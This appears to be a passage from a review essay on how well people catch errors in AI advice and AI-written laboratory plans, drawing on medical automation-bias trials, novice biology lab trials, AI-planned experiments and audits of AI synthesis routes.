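The strongest evidence for the value of expertise appears to come from a small study of radiology trainees. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had finished a breast-imaging rotation.

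The junior residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimates were correct, but in only 45.3% when they were wrong. The senior residents' accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% with correct estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. The senior residents also distrusted the wrong estimates. Their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, while the junior residents' median confidence was still 3 when it was wrong.

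Fourth-year trainees resisted wrong advice almost completely, while radiologists with 15 years of experience did not, probably because the tasks differed. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues described the findings in words, and the wrong estimates were typically about 40 percentage points away from the correct ones. A resident who knew what the findings meant could see that the estimate contradicted them. The radiologists in the mammography study had to judge the images themselves, so they had no written findings to check a wrong category against.

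In other trials, experience helped less. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied only slightly less on the AI. Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. The effect was clearest in younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to support firm conclusions. Still, they do not support the hope that scientists who are comfortable with AI will check it best.

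*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of people using AI to interpret data and make decisions. It reports conflicting findings, including on whether experts in a field show automation bias. The review attributes these conflicts to poorly described tasks, studies without a realistic context and too little testing with the people who would use the systems.

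Wrong advice misled radiologists reading mammograms, pathologists estimating tumour cells and doctors diagnosing patients, so working on familiar tasks does not fully protect experts. Whether the expert can easily check the particular claim seems to matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that automation bias grows as checking becomes harder. The teachers' results show that an easy check is still not enough if people don't make it.

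Experts also make the opposite mistake of underusing good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently failed to use much of its good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a similar result with real patients. A panel of experts rated about 92% of 1,000 urgent alerts from an LLM as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%.

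Doctors who ignore an alert are keeping to a plan they have already made, which takes no effort. Scientists who carry out an AI-generated plan usually have no plan of their own, and the AI's plan goes ahead unless they object. The same reluctance to change course would therefore lead them to follow it, so doctors' resistance to alerts is not good evidence that overreliance is a minor danger among these scientists.

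Experts may also lose skill as they use AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of examinations done without the AI afterwards. The study only compared three months before with three months after, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If the endoscopists' skill did decline, a scientist who could catch mistakes in an AI's plans in the first month might be less able to a year later.

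### From a diagnosis to an experiment

The doctors in these trials mostly gave a single answer to a finished case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of LLM support for diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, rather than consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information. An experiment also takes place over time, often days, and the executor can learn from it and stop it along the way.

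Extra days give the executor more chances to notice a mistake, but the readings are not independent. A figure that the executor accepted on Monday looks familiar on Tuesday, and by Wednesday they may be copying it from their own notes. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of catching a wrong concentration, five readings would catch it about two times in three, so the real rate is probably lower. The pathology study also gives little reason to think that time alone helps. People made as many wrong reversals without a time limit as with a ten-second countdown (19 of 280 in each case), though their errors were larger under the countdown.

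Physical feedback is a better reason to expect executors to catch more errors than doctors reading written cases. A balance, a pH meter or a control sample provides evidence that does not come from the planner. The doctors in Pakistan could not order a blood test to check GPT-4o's advice. But the plan often determines what the executor measures, and a faulty plan may leave out the control that would expose the fault. The executor may also ask the planner to interpret an odd result. If a step is dangerous, feedback can come too late to prevent harm.

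Being able to stop also helps less as the work goes on. Asking a question before the first step might take ten minutes, while stopping on the fourth day wastes three days of work and perhaps an irreplaceable sample. The best time to object is therefore before work starts, when the executor has only a written plan to go on. The medical trials apply most directly at that point, because the executor is in much the same position as a doctor with a written case and a page of AI advice.

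Doctors in the trials had to produce their own diagnosis, and Qazi and colleagues also required them to list the evidence for and against it. Scientists who carry out AI-generated plans seldom do anything similar, so the trials may underestimate how often they would let a wrong step through.

How well the trials apply also depends on the kind of step. Anyone who looks can work out that a volume is too large for its tube, just as they could work out that the teachers' list of correct answers was wrong. Choosing how long to run a familiar reaction is more like reading a mammogram, where experience helps but a wrong suggestion can still sway an expert. An entirely new condition has no counterpart in these studies, because researchers can score a response to wrong advice only if they already know the right answer, and nobody knows it yet for a new experiment.

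Executors would also struggle to learn from experience how often the planner is wrong, which they need to know to decide when a question is worth asking. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how poorly it performed because each saw its alerts one patient at a time, just as an executor sees an AI planner's work one experiment at a time.

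## Laboratory trials in which novices worked from AI instructions

Doctors can check AI advice against years of training, but people who have never worked in a laboratory have little to compare an instruction with, so a wrong step may seem as plausible to them as a right one. Their performance still matters for laboratories with AI planners, because developers of tools such as the LabOS goggles want beginners to do work that now takes an expert. Novices also took part in the largest randomised trial of AI help at a real laboratory bench.

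### Eight weeks with minimal guidance

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It wanted to know whether LLMs help untrained people acquire skills that could be used to cause harm. The trial therefore measured whether participants succeeded at laboratory tasks, and any evidence about how they handled bad advice is incidental.

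*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 76 participants had the internet without AI and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked towards goals such as keeping a batch of cells alive through several generations. They received no protocols and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

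Staff gave no technical help, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. A participant who doubted an LLM's instruction could ask the model again, try another model or search the web, but could not ask anyone who knew the answer. Every participant had taken a four-hour course on using LLMs, which covered how to deal with made-up output.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: keeping cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

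Similar completion rates provide almost no evidence about whether participants caught errors. Participants could have rejected the wrong advice and gained little from the rest, or followed all the advice and been hurt by the bad about as much as they were helped by the good.

The requests for materials are a little more informative. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and named wrong reagents. Participants with LLMs submitted their first request sooner than the internet group, but both groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. This pattern could arise if participants copied a model's list without checking it, or if they checked carefully but saved time on background reading. Hong and colleagues did not report which items on each request came from a model, so a wrong request could be a commission error or the participant's own mistake.

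Between weeks 2 and 8, participants who had LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the difficulty of the work alone probably doesn't explain the decline. Participants seem to have learned from experience that the models were less useful than they had expected. A single session in a flight simulator gives people little chance to learn this way.

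But participants who learn that a source often fails may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. They might question more of its answers, right and wrong alike, which would change their response bias but not their sensitivity. They might also keep following the advice because they have nothing better, as the students in Skitka's study did with an aid they underrated.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. A video can help someone notice a wrong instruction, because it shows what a healthy sample or a correct movement looks like and does not come from the model that wrote the instruction. Videos are also a good way to learn manual skills, and nobody recorded whether participants used them for that or to check the model's instructions. People with LLMs ran fewer web searches than the internet group, so they had fewer chances to find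 a page that contradicted the model.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise an incorrect response. This is plausible, since senior radiology residents resisted wrong estimates much better than junior ones did, but the trial did not test it.

### Carrying out a plan that could not work

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote about its lessons for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One question he left open was how to search hundreds of pages for the places where LLMs gave wrong advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, published an attempt at this for one part of the DNA task. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* examines how participants chose which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. The sequences contained the information needed to choose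 the right pieces, so a participant could in principle have found an error before starting any bench work.

The original analysis counted a request for materials as correct if it included the right pieces, even if it also included wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

| Participants with LLMs | Original count | Count from notebooks |
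|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right pieces and the right method | not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan in their last attempt that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out.

The figure of 31 out of 60 mixes several things, so it does not establish an overreliance rate of about 50%. Some of the 31 may have chosen the wrong pieces themselves or misunderstood good advice. Others may have received wrong advice and rejected it, which would place them among the 29. The count also covers only the last attempt, so it would include someone who started with the right pieces, spoiled the experiment through a handling error and then switched to a worse plan. Still, the figure is rare direct evidence from laboratory work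 that people with AI help often carry out faulty plans, and it comes from notebooks written during the work rather than from later interviews.

Participants could send their DNA product for sequencing and get the results within 24 hours. From a bad result, they could tell that the product was wrong, but not whether the plan or their own technique was at fault, and beginners have good reason to suspect their technique. The original figures also made inexperience look like the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 people who seemed to have the right materials succeeded (21%). Among the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded (41%).

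### A red button that did not exist

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. While designing the pilot, the researchers had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound as well as text. The chatbot frequently gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

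Nobody can carry out that instruction, and volunteers can see that it is wrong before they do anything, without knowing any biology, because it doesn't match the equipment. They might then tell someone, or they might press the most likely substitute, silently correcting the instruction without knowing the right answer. Romero-Severson and colleagues report the false instruction but not how often volunteers did either.

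The problem seemed to disappear when they switched to o1, an OpenAI model that participants used through text. In the pilot itself, ten staff members without laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with o1 and one without it succeeded. The paper gives totals of four and three after a second attempt, although the successes it describes in the internet-only group add up to two. With five people in each group, neither set of totals can show much about whether o1 helped. Some o1 users complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work.

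Unlike the participants in Cambridge, those at Los Alamos could get help from an expert when they said they were stuck. This is a useful safeguard against impossible instructions, which leave people stuck, but it helps less with a wrong concentration, which people can measure out without difficulty.

The two trials together show how much the evidence available to an executor depends on the kind of error.

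| Error in the instructions | When evidence of it appears | What the executor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A button that does not exist | Immediately, before any harm | The instruction is wrong |
| Poor care of living cells | Over hours or days, as the cells decline | Something is wrong, and there may be time to change course |
| The wrong pieces of DNA | After the work, if someone tests the product | The attempt failed, for reasons that are hard to separate |
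| A faulty measurement that gives a believable number | Possibly never | Nothing seems to be wrong |

The last row describes another task in the Cambridge trial, in which participants measured the amount of RNA in an unknown sample. Staff knew the true amount, so they could mark a believable answer as wrong. In a real experiment, nobody knows the true amount, so a believable but wrong measurement can affect the next plan.

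Differences in feedback might partly explain why the LLM group in the Cambridge trial did better than the internet group at keeping cells alive but not at joining DNA. Active Site reports that 69% of the LLM group succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55% of the internet group, while the figures for joining DNA were 16% and 18%. Participants whose cells look unhealthy can describe or photograph them and ask the model what to change, although about 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image. Participants with the wrong pieces of DNA see no such warning along the way. But the models also seem to have given better advice about cells, where participants mostly needed step-by-step instructions, so the trial cannot separate the effect of early feedback from the effect of better advice.

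Neither bench trial planted anomalous instructions or counted how often people questioned an instruction, so nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from them. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that future studies use mislabelled samples or incomplete reagents, which comes close to planting an anomaly. However, they propose this to make the task harder for people without AI, and the fault would be in the materials rather than in the plan. An experiment on deference would also need to include errors that show late, because even complete beginners would look like excellent safeguards if every error were immediately obvious.

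### What novices say about checking

A study done entirely on computers recorded more about how novices treat AI answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several LLMs and others with only the internet. After each task, participants described how they had worked and any times an LLM had misled them. The researchers used an LLM to categorize these comments.

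The comments suggest both deference and caution. Zhang and colleagues describe participants as highly deferential to the models' suggestions, and 80.5% of those with LLMs had at some point asked for a direct answer. Yet 83.1% said at least once that they had checked a model's output. That figure would include someone who checked only one answer out of 20. People can also misreport their own checking, as shown by the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that never appeared.

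Only 16.9% of participants with LLMs described correcting a major error, including errors of their own. Novices with LLMs answered only about 17% of the problems correctly overall, so many errors remained. Most of the gap between errors made and corrections reported probably arose because the checks were too shallow to find the errors, or because novices could not interpret what they found, though some participants may have fixed mistakes without mentioning it.

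Participants were also overconfident. When those with LLMs said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average. Those without LLMs scored about 35% at the same stated confidence, so access to AI did not create the overconfidence and may have reduced it slightly. This overconfidence is worrying for laboratory work because even people who would question a step they doubted will not stop to question one they feel sure about.

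Disagreement between models prompted some participants to look further. One noticed that Claude and Gemini gave contradictory answers and consulted outside sources. Another felt no particular difficulty because the models generally agreed. Of the participants with LLMs, 51.9% expressed uncertainty at some point about which model to believe. A laboratory with a single AI planner does not get this warning, although agreement between two models can also reassure people about an error that both make.

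These results do not show how often novices accepted wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues compared final scores, and a wrong final answer could come from a model, the participant or a misunderstanding between them.

Novices also had good reason to defer to the LLMs. Access to LLMs raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and greater deference was associated with better performance. On many of the problem sets, the models alone outscored novices who used them. On one test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49% and novices with LLMs scored 25%. Novices may have chosen weaker models or asked unclear questions, but some probably saw the right answer and rejected it. On a broader test called Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with LLMs scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

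Zhang and colleagues also argue that when an AI company refuses to help someone with dangerous biology, that person learns to look elsewhere, whereas a plausible wrong answer can make them more confident and lead them to a dead end. Giving wrong answers would work as a safeguard only if novices usually fail to notice the errors. The same failure would leave an honest beginner exposed to a planner that is wrong by accident or that someone has tampered with.

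### Better models and rarer mistakes

Both bench trials used models that are now well out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in Cambridge, and suggest that a trial with more advanced models could find a larger benefit from AI. Active Site plans to repeat its study as models improve and thinks it could extend the method to people with more training, such as PhD students. In his METR essay, Righetti calls for running trials of this kind about twice a year.

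Completion rates could rise in a new trial even if people had not become better at catching errors, because someone who follows every instruction succeeds more often when more of the instructions are correct.

The errors that remain may be harder to spot. At Los Alamos, references to a nonexistent red button seemed to stop after a change of model, while the later models in Cambridge still recommended the wrong DNA. Two cases from different laboratories are thin evidence for a trend, and the change from video and sound to text may have mattered as much as the change of model. But if AI planners tend to lose their obvious mistakes first, the people carrying out their plans will increasingly face mistakes that show up only after the work is over, if at all.

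## Projects in which chemists and biologists ran AI-made plans

Trained scientists have carried out AI-made plans in several published projects. The researchers behind these projects wanted to show what their AI systems could do, so they did not plant faulty instructions or count how often anyone objected. Their papers still show how much of each plan the scientists were free to question, and sometimes what they changed.

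### From choosing the experiments to only running them

Scientists had the most say in the work with Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists read its 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five to test on cancer cells, and three worked. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this disease. They gave the system no expert feedback this time, but experts still picked the three drugs to test, and one worked. The tests followed established methods, so the people running them did not have to trust an unfamiliar procedure from an AI.

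These experts did much more than carry out a plan. They tested only five of the first 30 candidates, but this is weak evidence of how readily they would question a bad instruction, because a laboratory with room for five tests has to drop 25 candidates even if all 30 are good. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends saying that selected candidates worked against particular cells in tests that experts guided. This is a smaller claim than saying that an AI discovered a treatment.

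Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, made more of the choices. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) gave it the name of an eye disease, and it selected a laboratory test and ranked 30 existing drugs to try. The scientists tested its top five and later ten from a second list. Robin only outlined the experiment, so they had to work out the detailed procedure. For example, they took drug doses from the literature and used the highest when they found several. They also replaced one material that Robin had suggested with another that was available. They made this swap for convenience, not to challenge the plan, and they reported it and the reason for it, so it was not a silent correction.

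A scientist also separately analysed the data on Robin's most successful drug. Robin calculated that the drug increased the cells' activity 7.5-fold, while the scientist calculated a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar apart from a small background correction, which leaves the roughly fourfold difference unexplained. They presented the AI's figure as the result and gave the human one in brackets. Having a person repeat an AI's analysis offers little protection if nobody resolves the differences between the two results.

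Experts' judgments of AI proposals can also be inconsistent. When Ghareeb and colleagues showed experts the same pair of Robin's candidates more than once, the experts chose the same candidate only 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, three laboratory scientists ranked AI-written protocols without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with one another only moderately. Experts would probably agree more about an obvious mistake than about two plausible ideas. Still, an expert who passes over an AI's proposal has not necessarily found anything wrong with it.

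In the Virtual Lab, people also handed over most of the discussion to AI. Stanford University (2025) describes how a researcher gives a problem to an AI "principal investigator", which assembles a team of other AI agents. The team designed 92 nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies, and laboratory tests found that two of them bound to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. According to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly*, people contributed about 1% of the words in the agents' meetings. That figure may understate their influence, since they offered guidance at key moments and one sentence can redirect a project. For the people at the bench, however, the AI's proposal was mainly a list of protein sequences. They could question little of it by eye, because a wrong letter in a sequence doesn't look odd the way a wrong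 temperature does.

### Following the plan to the letter

The scientists in OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) did almost nothing except carry out the AI's plans. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 propose changes to a standard method of joining pieces of DNA and getting them into bacteria. Scientists tested the changes and returned the results, which GPT-5 used to propose the next batch. Over five rounds, it proposed 44 variants of the joining reaction. Apart from postponing variants that needed special reagents to a later round, people contributed only "clarifying questions" to the plans. OpenAI does not say how many questions there were or what they concerned.

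In a separate round, GPT-5 proposed 13 ways to get the DNA into the bacteria. The best one included a handling step that scientists generally avoid because the cells are fragile. The cells tolerated it, and efficiency rose more than 30-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for the best change to the joining reaction. So the largest gain in the project came from a step that an experienced scientist might have left out or made gentler. If someone had done so without reporting it, OpenAI would probably have concluded that the idea was unremarkable.

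Following that step was reasonable even for a scientist who expected it to fail, because the experiment was harmless, a failure would have delayed the work by a day or two, and the team was comparing every variant with the standard method. Following a step despite such doubts would be harder to defend if the sample were irreplaceable or the reaction dangerous.

OpenAI had a reason to limit human input, because it wanted to attribute any new idea to the model rather than to the scientists. Other teams trying to demonstrate an AI's abilities have the same reason. If a scientist improves the plan, the results no longer show what the AI can do by itself, so scientists in these projects probably question the plan less than they would in ordinary research.

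Biomni, a biomedical AI agent from a team led by Stanford researchers, writes complete protocols. For the preprint *Biomni*, expert reviewers judged protocols for ten DNA-cloning tasks without knowing who had written them. They rated Biomni's as equal to those of a scientist with more than five years of experience and better than those of a trainee. A scientist then followed one of Biomni's cloning protocols exactly, and both bacterial colonies the scientist checked contained the right DNA. The task was routine and ended with a reliable test that would have revealed an error. This single trial used a sound protocol, so it didn't test whether the scientist would have noticed a faulty one.

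The same preprint contains an AI output that somebody probably should have questioned. A researcher gave Biomni months of readings from 30 people who wore glucose and temperature sensors. It reported that body temperature rose by an average of 2.19°C after meals, and by up to 15.56°C in some individuals. Human body temperature does not rise by 15°C after a meal, so a loose or recently attached sensor is a far more likely explanation. The preprint nevertheless treats the differences between people as a sign of different metabolisms. This was data analysis, not bench work, but noticing the problem required only basic knowledge of human body temperature.

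| Project | What the AI supplied | What people decided or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Ranked drug candidates | Chose which drugs to test and used established methods |
| Robin | A type of test, ranked drugs and an outline | Worked out the procedure, set doses and replaced one material |
| Virtual Lab | Protein designs | Set the problem and gave guidance in the AI agents' meetings |
| GPT-5 with Red Queen Bio | Variants of a protocol | Postponed some variants and asked clarifying questions |
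| Biomni's cloning test | A complete protocol | Set the task, then followed the protocol exactly |

### How chemists review a synthesis route

Chemists have judged plans from software for much longer. A synthesis-planning program starts with the molecule a chemist wants and works backwards, one reaction at a time, to ingredients a laboratory can buy. The result is a *route*, a sequence of reactions that a chemist can read in full before anyone starts work.

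The chemist asks whether similar reactions have worked before, whether each reaction will happen at the right place on the molecule, and whether another part of the molecule will react instead. The chemist also checks whether the intermediate products are stable and whether the order of steps makes sense. In *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis*, Sadowski, Radusinović and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of review into a scoring system in which chemists with PhDs give each reaction one of four grades.

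| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safe bet | Fully reliable |
| Worthwhile | Plausible, with a moderate risk of failure |
| Rather not | High risk of major difficulties |
| Nonsense | Effectively impossible |

The chemists also record the kind of problem they found, such as an unstable compound or a reaction at the wrong place. The whole route gets the grade of its worst reaction. This is strict, but one impossible step can make all the others useless. Small error rates also add up. If each reaction independently has a 95% chance of being sound, a five-step route has only about a 77% chance of containing no bad step.

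The review relies heavily on precedent. Sadowski and colleagues say that chemists will reject a route untested if it contains a reaction with no known method. Their planning software likewise discards reactions unlike any in its database. This is sensible for a company that needs a particular molecule by a deadline, but a research group looking for new chemistry would lose some sound, unfamiliar ideas along with the nonsense.

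Precedent can also make a flawed plan look sound. In *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis*, Morgunov and Batista (2025) examined a route with an implausible seven-ingredient step. The same step was already in the reference route that researchers use to score such software, so checking the plan against that reference would have seemed to confirm the mistake. Newer programs that avoided the step scored worse.

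Error-detection rates are likely to be higher in route review than at the bench. Reviewers have the job of looking for faults, and they work at a desk with the whole plan and databases that don't come from the planner. A scientist carrying out the plan may have one page of instructions and a timer running.

### The early blind comparison and the routes chemists changed

In 2018, Marwin Segler and colleagues published a double-blind test in which chemists compared synthesis routes from the team's software with routes from the scientific literature. According to Sadowski and colleagues, the chemists found the software's routes as good as the published ones or better, which was a first for computer-generated routes. But the test covered only nine molecules, and it recorded which route the chemists preferred without counting the serious errors in each.

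The chemists were blinded to which route came from the machine, so the comparison also can't measure deference. To test for it, researchers would need to show chemists the same flawed route with different labels, as Goulas and colleagues did with wrong grading advice for teachers.

*ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of how chemists change an AI's plan. In the ReTRACE system, an LLM plans synthesis routes with the help of specialised chemistry software. Chemists reviewed and revised its routes for two complicated molecules, then made both molecules. The paper shows the original and revised routes together and explains the changes.

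For the first molecule, the chemists objected that one part of it would react at the wrong time, so they used a version with that part covered by a temporary chemical cap. They also thought a key joining reaction came too late, when the molecule would be bulky and one of its bonds might break, so they moved the reaction to the beginning. For the second molecule, they kept most of the plan and changed mainly the starting materials and practical details.

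The other projects mostly lack visible objections like these. But nobody ran the original routes, so nobody knows whether the objections were correct. The revised routes worked, but the originals might have worked too, perhaps with less product. A laboratory could find out whether such objections are correct by occasionally running both versions when the work is cheap and safe.

Xie and colleagues did not use the experimental outcomes to train ReTRACE. Recording the chemists' objections helps readers of the paper, but ReTRACE may put the joining reaction too late again unless someone feeds those objections back to it in another way.

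### How often current AI plans are wrong

How far a scientist should defer to a planner depends partly on how often it errs, and some of the best current figures on this are for synthesis routes. Xie and colleagues audited routes automatically, using software to check the structures and then an LLM to look for reactions that would not work. The table gives the share of target molecules in three test sets for which the planner's first-choice route passed.

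| Planner | 190 molecules | 141 molecules | 30 molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing routes directly | 32.1% | 40.4% | 30.0% |
| Retro*, a conventional search program | 73.7% | 80.9% | 53.3% |
| ReTRACE with GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.8% | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| ReTRACE with Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| ReTRACE with GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 99.3% | 96.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well with ReTRACE's chemistry tools as without them, so a chemist needs to know more about a plan than which model made it. Changing the model inside ReTRACE also mattered. With GPT-6.2 Astra, only six of the 361 first-choice routes failed, or about one in 60. A chemist who reviews one route a week would see roughly one failure a year and so get little practice at spotting failures.

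That failure rate is approximate. A chemist who reviewed 59 routes agreed with the audit on 57 of them, but the review wasn't blind and covered routes to only six molecules. The two disagreements are about 3% of the routes, more than the failure rate the audit found for the best planner. The audit also checks only whether the reactions make chemical sense, not whether they give a useful amount of product under the stated conditions. The chemists' worries about the late joining reaction were mostly about whether it would give enough product under those conditions.

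The weaker planner's failures illustrate what a reviewer has to catch. Of the 1,250 candidate routes that ReTRACE produced with GPT-5.6 Sol for the largest test set, 39.8% failed. In about 23% of the failed routes, carbon atoms appeared without a source or disappeared, an error that a student could find by counting atoms. Another 35% or so produced a molecule with its parts connected wrongly. About a third contained a reaction with no known mechanism, which takes knowledge of chemistry to recognise.

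Xie and colleagues also found that steps failed the audit more often when fewer of the prediction programs ReTRACE consults had proposed them. The failure rate was 28.6% for steps proposed by only one program, 1.8% for two, and 0.2% for three or more. A planner that displayed how many programs proposed each step would give chemists a better reason to question a step than its strangeness alone, although a new idea might also come from only one program.

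Errors can also occur when a biological plan is turned into exact instructions. Jiang and colleagues tested whether AI systems could convert protocols into code for laboratory robots. Their own system, ProtoPilot, produced code that passed checks of its syntax, settings and fit with the equipment in 96.6% of 294 tasks, compared with 35.0% for the best general-purpose model. A robot's software can reject a volume outside its range, but a person given the same instruction on paper has to notice the error.

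### Choosing experiments and recognising hazards

AI systems are much worse at deciding which biology experiment to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from the records of real laboratory projects. Each AI agent received the evidence available when the laboratory made a decision, and graders compared the agent's answer with that decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The best agent met 9% of the criteria about experiment design. None of the five agents met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

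The laboratory's decision may not have been the only good one, so some answers counted as failures could be reasonable alternatives. Reilly and colleagues also work for a company that sells tasks of this kind, which gives it an interest in finding weaknesses. Even so, these scores are far below the best results on synthesis routes. A chemist could reasonably trust a good planner's route to a molecule and still ask why that molecule should be next.

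Questioning the planner may also improve the plan. For five decisions that every agent had got wrong, Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint about where to look in the evidence, without stating the answer. It then got all five right. One hint was to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, and the score on that decision rose from 20% to 75%. The hint writers knew the answers, so a scientist carrying out a plan could not expect to do as well. But the scientist can ask what an experiment would rule out without knowing the answer, and this might guide the planner in a similar way.

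A second AI would not have helped with some of these errors. In one task, all five agents chose the laboratory condition with the higher peak on a chart and overlooked a broad shoulder that showed poor-quality material. Every agent failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria, nearly half.

The ability of AI models to predict what a change to a protocol will do seems to fall in between. On LabWorkBench, a test that uses private data from real laboratory work, OpenAI reports scores of 63.2% for its specialised model GPT-Rosalind and 55.8% for GPT-5.5. This ability matters when a scientist carrying out a plan asks the AI that wrote it whether a substitution is acceptable.

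An AI planner can choose a good reaction and overlook its dangers, so safety needs to be measured separately. LabSafety Bench tests AI models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. Gaulin's *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making* reports that none of the 19 models tested exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Several scored below 50% on the improper use of equipment, even though some commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions. Newer and larger models were not necessarily safer.

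Those results predate the latest models, which may do better. A model that fails to identify a hazard will usually leave the warning out of its protocol, and the scientist may then overlook the hazard too, which is an omission error.

### What published projects leave out

All five biology projects reported successes, and projects that fail are less likely to be published. Ling (2026), in *Meet Biomni*, quotes the project's supervisor as saying more than 10,000 scientists use Biomni for everyday tasks. Hardly any of that work will appear in a paper about how well people followed the instructions.

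The papers report some failures. Two of Co-Scientist's first five drugs had little or no effect, and the effects of many of GPT-5's best-looking changes shrank when the scientists repeated them. But scientists test hypotheses because they don't know the answer, so a drug that doesn't work isn't evidence that the instructions for the test were wrong or that anyone should have refused to carry them out. Success rates for AI ideas therefore don't measure error rates in AI protocols.

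Silent correction distorts the published evidence further, because the plan gets credit for the executor's work.

| What the executor does with a wrong step | Likely result | What readers probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it | The experiment fails | No paper, or a failed idea |
| Corrects it silently | The experiment works | A successful AI plan |
| Questions it and records the change | The experiment works | A plan that needed correction |

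The first two rows both make AI plans look more reliable than they are. The executor missed the problem in one and caught it in the other, but both rows hide this. Reading more success stories would not show how common either behaviour is.

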